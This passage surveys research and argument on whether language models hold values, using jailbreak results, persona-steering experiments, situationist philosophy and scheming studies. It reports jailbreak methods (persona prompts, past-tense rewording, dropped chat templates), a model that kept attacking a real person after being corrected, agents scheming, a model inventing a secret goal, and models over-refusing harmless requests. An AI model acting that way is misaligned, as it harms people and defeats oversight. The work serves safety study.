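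Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. The models' answers clustered in a narrow region at or beyond the edge of the human range. They also found that models can be much more consistent than accurate. On a task of predicting which emoji belonged to a tweet, GPT-4o's consistency exceeded its accuracy by 39 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3's by 53. This task has little to do with values, but moral judgments could have the same gap, and there is usually no answer key to reveal it.

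## Arguments from fragile behavior to missing values, and the replies

The clinical choices in VALUEPRISM were stable, but nobody in those cases was trying to talk the model out of its recommendation. According to one popular argument, stability of that kind is weak evidence that a model has values, because if a paragraph of text can turn a model against its values, it never really had them.

### The jailbreak argument

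A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. The argument runs as follows:

1. Text alone can put any current language model into an unaligned mode.
2. If text alone can put a system into an unaligned mode, that system has not internalized its values.
3. So no current language model has internalized its values.

People who argue this way usually grant that models understand human values fairly well and act on them by default, but they deny that a default preference amounts to a commitment.

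Lower success rates do not refute the first premise, because it requires only one successful text. But the premise refers to a *mode*, which suggests a lasting change in behavior across many topics. A model that answers a past-tense question after refusing it in the present tense has given one bad reply and may well refuse the next request. Most flips under trivial perturbations therefore support a weaker claim than the first premise.

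The second premise depends on what "internalize" means. If it means that no text could make the system act against the value, the premise is true by definition, and the conclusion just repeats that jailbreaks exist. If it means that the value regularly helps produce the system's behavior, the premise needs an argument, because a value can do that and still sometimes be overridden.

One reply is that language models can describe values without internalizing them. A person can describe the morals of a culture she rejects and predict what its members would say about a new case. On this view, the achievement of language models is that they can do the same for human values in general, which nobody previously knew how to make a machine do. Developers can use these descriptions to guide or check another system, even if the right text could mislead either the language model or that system, and they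 can add components that stop bad output. It is therefore a mistake, on this view, to demand that the language model resist every prompt by itself.

Defenders of this reply accept the conclusion but dispute its importance. The evidence supports their distinction, since models represent harm separately from refusing, and Claude Mythos 5 could state that its attack would harm a real person while continuing the attack. The proposed remedy is less secure, because a checker built from a language model is also sensitive to surface changes. The HarmBench judge, for example, missed far more harmful replies when they were written as stories. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests and a checker misses 12% of harmful answers. If the failures are unrelated, 0.6% of harmful requests get a harmful answer that the checker misses. If the same odd phrasing causes both failures, the figure could be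 as high as 5%.

### Whether a person would pass

The second premise is a claim about systems in general, so it should hold for people too. Alzola (2012), in *The Possibility of Virtue*, reviews Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. In the first set of experiments, 65% went up to the 450-volt maximum. When participants could choose the level themselves, only 3% gave the maximum. When the experimenter left the room and gave the orders by phone, 21% obeyed.

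By the second premise, those participants had not internalized the value of not hurting innocent strangers. The others had passed the test only for the particular words the experimenter used. A defender of the argument can accept this, but then hardly anyone has internalized any value, and the conclusion is no longer a criticism of language models in particular.

People may still be much harder to manipulate than models. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that they are, especially when the stakes are high and they have time to think, and that officials trained to protect state secrets are remarkably resistant to trickery. But someone trying to trick an official gets few attempts, and the official remembers them, while someone attacking a model can start each attempt with a model that remembers nothing. Nobody has tested people under these conditions.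 If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%. In practice, successes cluster on certain requests, so the formula overstates the risk for most requests.

The comparison with people looks worse for models when the perturbation is trivial. A pharmacist who won't sell a drug without a prescription is unlikely to change her mind because the customer's note contains a typing error. A more defensible second premise would therefore be that a system doesn't hold a value robustly if irrelevant changes often alter the outcome. That premise is plausible, but it no longer supports a conclusion about every model and every value. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, ordinary rewordings turned a safe reply unsafe for only a minority of requests.

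### Refusals as misgeneralized goals

Andreoletti draws a broader conclusion in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its developers meant to teach. Inner misalignment is the resulting mismatch between the goal training rewards and the goal the system acquires.

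The argument covers only plainly harmful requests. Andreoletti says the training signal was right in these cases, because nobody rewarded a model for giving the harmful answer. The model can also identify the answer as harmful, because its training data includes much of what people have written on the subject. Yet it stops refusing when a request differs enough from those in its safety training. It must therefore have learned narrow proxies that produced correct refusals in training, instead of the rule against helping people cause serious harm.

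Andreoletti uses this to argue against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will naturally converge on human values because those values pervade their training data. If the view were right, a rule against helping with obvious serious harm should be among the easiest to teach. The rule is simple to state and common in the data, and developers, who have strong commercial reasons to succeed, have spent years reinforcing it.

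It is doubtful that a lost refusal shows a misgeneralized goal. A model that refuses a request in the present tense but answers it in the past tense need not have another goal that both replies serve. It could have the intended goal and pursue it badly, or have only partial rules that don't add up to a goal. Andreoletti anticipates the first possibility and replies that a mere lack of robustness doesn't fit a model that knows the rule and breaks it anyway. But whether the model has that knowledge when it replies varies from case to case. Chua and colleagues found that a model playing a different persona still represented a request as harmful before replying, whereas an adversarial rewording suppressed that representation.

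The restriction to plainly harmful requests also excludes much of the evidence on trivial perturbations. Larsen's least stable prompts were about copyright, and those about self-harm were among the most stable. Andreoletti's list of "cheap tricks" includes translation, but Zhou and colleagues found that only one of their five models became significantly less safe in Chinese.

The post is stronger as an argument against alignment by default, because that view predicts success without much effort, and developers have needed a lot. Andreoletti adds that even if developers finally ended jailbreaks, this would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because it would have taken years of trial and error. That is fair, but it also means the argument leaves open whether developers can align models with effort.

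### Deception and changes of persona

Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that a jailbroken model may have believed a lie. If a host falsely tells a cooking assistant that his guest has outgrown her almond allergy, and the assistant supplies the cake recipe, it is mistaken about the guest but still cares whether she gets hurt. One reader pointed out that many jailbreaks describe unusual circumstances that would justify answering if they were real. On this reading, the model is gullible but still aligned. The reader took the success of such stories as evidence that models have absorbed a moral system, because a moral excuse should have no special effect on a model that doesn't recognize moral reasons.

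The same reader noted, without giving figures, that a carefully tuned jailbreak usually becomes much less effective when someone paraphrases it, which weakens this inference. A paraphrase preserves the excuse, so the jailbreak's effect must depend partly on its exact wording. Researchers could test whether the justification matters by pairing each excuse with a story of the same length and emotional tone that wouldn't justify an answer. If both worked equally well, the model would not be responding to the justification. The few results on stated purposes don't suggest that models are generally eager to accept them, and mentioning safety research made some models refuse more often.

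The replays of the Mythos 5 incident directly test the deception reply in one case. A false belief that the targets were part of an exercise may have contributed to the original attack, but it can't explain why the model continued after the researchers had corrected that belief.

The other objection was that a different persona may be answering. On this view, only the characters a model plays have goals or values. Asking whether the model itself is aligned would be like asking whether the human race is left-handed. When a prompt makes the model play a character who answers every request, the usual assistant is still aligned but is no longer replying.

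Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this happens in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters, and averaged the activations for each. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. They also gave the models 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt assigning a persona likely to comply. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the questions alone.

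To test whether leaving the assistant persona was responsible, Lu and colleagues stopped two of the models from moving too far along the axis. Their method, activation capping, replaces an activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. An activation already at 7 stays as it is. Capping several layers in this way cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. So the change of persona caused a good part of the harm. If the starting rates were between 65% and 88%, though, a 60% cut would still leave harmful replies in roughly 26% to 35% of cases.

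Distance from the assistant also explains only part of what makes a persona dangerous. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful replies.

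The two objections cover different kinds of flip:

| Change to the input | Could the model have a false belief? | Could another persona be answering? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about the facts or the user's purpose | yes | usually not |
| Assigned role | sometimes, if the role comes with a false story | yes |
| Missing or altered chat template | no | possibly |
| Past tense | possibly, if it makes the danger seem to be over | unlikely |
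| Request for a poem | no | possibly |
| Request for a list, stray character, typing error | no | unlikely |
| Accurate translation or paraphrase | no | unlikely |
| Identical request, repeated | no | only by chance |

Changing the format involves no deception, since a request for a list contains no false information about what the list is for. The persona reply is little better at explaining most of the lower rows. Lu and colleagues found that practical how-to questions, bounded tasks and editing kept models close to the default assistant, while emotional disclosures, demands that a model reflect on its own nature, and requests for a particular author's voice moved them away from it. A question about how people used to do something looks more like the first group. Nobody seems to have measured where past-tense questions fall on the axis, but it would be easy to test.

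The persona reply also assumes that the assistant's values disappear when the assistant isn't speaking, which is only partly true. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a *user* who was about to flip a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model completed the message with the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the safety-trained model consistently leaned toward its preferred task, while the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Safety-trained models also strongly resist continuing certain extremely harmful texts that aren't formatted as conversations. Some of what the model learned in training therefore applies beyond the assistant's own turns, either as a preference of the model or as a trait that carries over to other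 characters.

In reply to the persona objection, Andreoletti argued that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. He divides alignment by default into two claims, that developers can easily train an aligned persona and that they can easily make it dominate. He considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second claim and weaker evidence against the first. Lu and colleagues' findings fit this division. When they steered base models along the Assistant Axis, the models wrote more often as helpful people such as therapists and consultants, so pretraining had already supplied much of the character. They also conclude that later training ties models to this character only loosely.

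### Dispositions without deliberation

Millière attributes jailbreaks to models' lack of a capacity to reason through conflicts between norms. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. The philosopher W. D. Ross described a similar conflict between keeping a promise and preventing a serious accident. Both are obligations, and the agent has to weigh them to decide what to do. People who are tired or under pressure often respond to such conflicts intuitively and choose badly. But they can also notice the conflict, think it through and overrule their first response.

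According to Millière, safety training gives a model nothing comparable. It strengthens dispositions to respond to certain kinds of prompts in certain ways, and when two dispositions conflict, the model follows the one that the prompt's wording activates more strongly. An attacker therefore only has to emphasize the harm of not helping. Training on that attack strengthens refusal for similar prompts, but the next attacker finds something else to emphasize.

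Millière mainly discusses prompts that deliberately set norms against each other. A typing error doesn't do this, but every harmful request already sets helpfulness against harmlessness. If the outcome depends on which disposition the wording activates more strongly, a small change could reverse it when the two are nearly balanced. This would explain why flips cluster on a minority of requests, and why they go both ways, since a harmless request that sounds alarming involves the same conflict.

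Training a model to reason may not supply the missing deliberation. Millière tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that it sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. OpenAI trained o1 to reason about written safety policies, and it resisted attacks better than GPT-4o on one benchmark, but the most effective techniques still succeeded 28% of the time. Millière regards this kind of training as promising but incomplete. Real deliberation would require a model to detect conflicts between norms in unfamiliar settings, judge how much each norm matters there, resolve the conflict on principle, and act on the result.

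Later models meet some of these requirements better than others. In the red-team study of Claude Fable 5, single rewordings that added an argument for complying almost never succeeded. These are close to the attacks Millière had in mind, and their low success rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that emphasis alone decides the outcome. But it doesn't prove that the model weighs the arguments, because a model that ignored every argument for helping would do just as well. Only tests with good arguments for helping could distinguish the two.

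The last requirement, acting on the result, seems to be separate from the capacity to deliberate. When Bach and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B a harmful opening, its explicit deliberation about safety rarely led to a safe reply. They then trained it to suppress tokens that its base model favored. This training didn't teach the model to weigh norms, but afterward such deliberation usually led to a safe reply. This suggests the model's problem had been more a failure to act on its reasoning than an inability to reason about norms.

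Mythos 5 shows a different weakness. It did reason about whether its target was real, but its clearly invalid arguments all favored the conclusion that let it continue. People rationalize too, so being able to deliberate doesn't guarantee better conduct in people or models. Millière's argument needs evidence that training in moral reasoning reduces flips more than an equal amount of other safety training, and the comparisons so far don't isolate that effect.

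Millière also considers methods that change a model's internal states directly, but objects that attackers can get around them and that these methods greatly increase refusals of harmless requests. The first objection still holds, but later results from Chua and colleagues count against the second, since their method cut the success of attacks to less than a quarter while reducing over-refusal.

### How much consistency a trait requires

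Philosophers had a similar dispute about people well before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes situationism, the position of Gilbert Harman and John Doris, who used psychology experiments to argue that most people lack traits such as compassion and honesty, at least as philosophers in Aristotle's tradition understand them.

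One of the experiments tested whether people would help a stranger pick up dropped papers. Of those who had just found a dime in a phone booth, 88% helped, compared with 4% of the others. Attempts to replicate this study ran into problems, but other research on mood and helping found a similar pattern. In another experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. 70% tried to help when they were alone, but 7% did when a stranger sat beside them and did nothing.

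Harman and Doris argued that a compassionate person's willingness to help shouldn't depend on finding a dime. They weren't just pointing out that people often behave badly, since participants who found a dime behaved well. The argument from trivial perturbations has the same structure, in that a model's refusal shouldn't depend on the tense of a verb, and many of the same replies apply.

Doris distinguishes stability, behaving the same way when a similar situation recurs, from consistency, behaving that way across many different situations where the trait is relevant. He accepts that people have stable *local* traits, such as honesty in one particular setting, but denies that most have consistent global ones. A model that always refuses a request phrased in the present tense and always answers it in the past tense has two stable local dispositions, while a model that sometimes refuses and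 sometimes answers the identical request doesn't have even a stable local disposition toward it.

The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues proposed that personality consists partly of stable if–then patterns. A child at a summer camp might reliably become aggressive when an adult warned him but not when another child teased him. His behavior seems inconsistent only to an observer who groups the situations differently from how he experiences them. A model might similarly respond to whether a user seems to want an explanation or something usable, and its replies would then look erratic to a researcher who groups requests by topic. But a regular pattern isn't necessarily a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mischel's theory leaves open whether the patterns amount to virtues, vices or a mixture.

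Some of Harman and Doris's critics suggest that competing virtues explain the results, so that Milgram's participants were compassionate but gave too much weight to obedience. A similar idea for models is that helpfulness outweighs harmlessness. This could explain why a persuasive argument changes a reply, but not why a typing error does, since the error gives no reason to favor either value. Other critics reply that virtue has always been rare, so the results are unsurprising. This defends virtue as an ideal but concedes that most people fall short of it.

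Alzola argues that situationists are wrong to infer character from behavior alone. Doing the right thing isn't sufficient for a virtue, since someone may be honest only out of fear of being caught, and it isn't necessary on every occasion, since a generous person can have a lapse. Aristotle also distinguished vice from weakness of will, in which a person knows what is right but fails to do it. Some of Milgram's participants trembled and begged to stop but kept obeying, whereas another who went to 450 volts seemed completely indifferent, so the voltages alone don't show how differently they reacted.

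The second of the three accounts of a flip, in which a value is weakly connected to behavior, roughly describes weakness of will in a model. But Alzola's defense has a drawback. If no amount of bad behavior counted against someone's having a virtue, knowing that they had it would not help us predict what they would do. Signs of distress provide some independent evidence of a conflict in people, but a model's sentence expressing reluctance may just be a familiar way to begin a reply. Evidence of a conflict in a model therefore has to come from its internal states or from changes in its behavior when the relevant facts change.

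The classic research on cheating suggests how a trait can exist without fixing each act. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May gave schoolchildren many opportunities to cheat. Copying from an answer key on one test correlated at 0.70 with copying on a similar test later, but only at 0.29 with working on after time was up. Suppose that every pair of tests correlated at r = 0.29. The correlation between a child's average over k tests and the same child's average over k others would then be

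kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is 0.80 for k = 10. One act would say little about the next, but ten acts would predict the following ten rather well. (Alzola doubts that honesty is a single trait at all, because the reasons against cheating, lying and stealing differ.)

Whether an average is good enough depends on the stakes. Doris gives the example of parents hiring a babysitter. They want to be confident that he won't harm their children next Tuesday evening, and a broadly admirable record would not reassure them. Developers are in the same position when answering a request even once could do great damage.

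### Having a value and acting on it

"Does the model have the value?" runs together whether harm affects its decision at all, how much weight harm carries, and whether the decision comes out right when other things vary. A toy model separates them. Let the probability of a refusal be

P(refusal) = σ(wH + bF − c), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

H is 1 if the request is harmful, F is 1 if it is tidily written, and each is 0 otherwise. The weights w and b measure how strongly harm and tidiness, respectively, push toward refusing, and c is the push toward helping that a refusal has to overcome. The last four columns give the percentage of requests refused.

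| Type of model | w, b, c | Harmful, tidy | Harmful, untidy | Harmless, tidy | Harmless, untidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value | 0, 6, 3 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Weak value | 3, 0, 2 | 73 | 73 | 12 | 12 |
| Strong value, unreliable | 6, 6, 8 | 98 | 12 | 12 | 0.03 |
| Strong value, reliable | 6, 0, 3 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |

The model with no value and the model with a strong but unreliable value look almost the same on harmful requests, since untidy writing gets these requests past both. They differ on tidy harmless requests, of which the model with no value refuses 95% and the unreliable model refuses 12%. An experiment that only counts how many harmful requests get through can't distinguish a missing value from an overridden one, however large the effect.

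Rewording doesn't affect the model with a weak value, so a comparison of average refusal rates would find no difference. But if it received the same harmful request twice, it would refuse once and answer once 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). A weak value can therefore show up as inconsistent responses to identical requests rather than sensitivity to wording.

Real models have far more than two weights, and their flips depend on much more than tidiness. Still, several models that Budathoki and colleagues tested kept refusing most harmful requests without their chat template, and leading models now answer nearly all harmless requests in the ordinary format. Neither result fits a model whose refusals depend only on form. The jailbreak argument infers that a value is absent because behavior is unreliable, and the table shows why that inference is invalid. A value that counts as strong doesn't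 make the system safe either, because the third model still answers 88% of untidy harmful requests.

### The same standard for bad conduct

If fragile refusals count against good values, fragile misconduct should count against bad goals. Harman and Doris accepted the equivalent conclusion about people. They argued that most people lack global vices as well as global virtues, so that a participant who obeyed Milgram's experimenter was not thereby a cruel person. (Some philosophers disagree and think that the evidence fits widespread vice.)

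Models' bad behavior can be just as sensitive to the situation as their safe behavior. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers or users don't want it to have. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman et al., 2026) reports that agents prompted to scheme did so far less often when they lost a single tool. An explicit prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5's attacks, and emergent misalignment was also brittle in some experiments.

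Supplied text alone can make a model appear to have a goal. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a statement that it must not reveal its secret goal, the model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example of a dangerous AI goal. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, and think the model was drawing on familiar portrayals of AI in its pretraining data. The continuation is weak evidence that Opus 4 wanted to make paperclips, and a harmful answer that follows a supplied opening is likewise weak evidence that a model lacks concern about harm.

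Under the same standard, a drop in misconduct doesn't always show that a goal is fragile. A typing error has no bearing on whether a harmful request deserves a refusal, but a tool may be what makes a scheme possible, so removing it can stop the misconduct without changing the goal. The equivalent of the two-sided test would vary features that don't matter to the suspected goal, such as file names, and separately vary whether misconduct would advance it. If misconduct depended on whether it would advance the goal and not on the file names, that would be evidence of a goal. In Hopman and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to scheme came from the prompt, so the result is better evidence of how the agents carried out that instruction than of goals they had acquired in training.

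Bad goals are harder to assess than good values because a model may hide them. A model with a harmful goal may have a reason to behave well when it suspects a test, but a model that cares about avoiding harm has no similar reason to behave badly. Good behavior in a test is therefore compatible with both, so it matters that the newer Claude models suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5 did.

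The consequences of a mistake also differ. An agent that attacks a real target in one run out of 10,000 would do so about 100 times in a million runs, and the other 999,900 runs wouldn't undo the damage. Developers therefore have good reason to guard against harmful conduct even when it is too rare and too dependent on circumstances to reveal a goal. They would need the same precautions for a model that had good values but occasionally failed to act on them.
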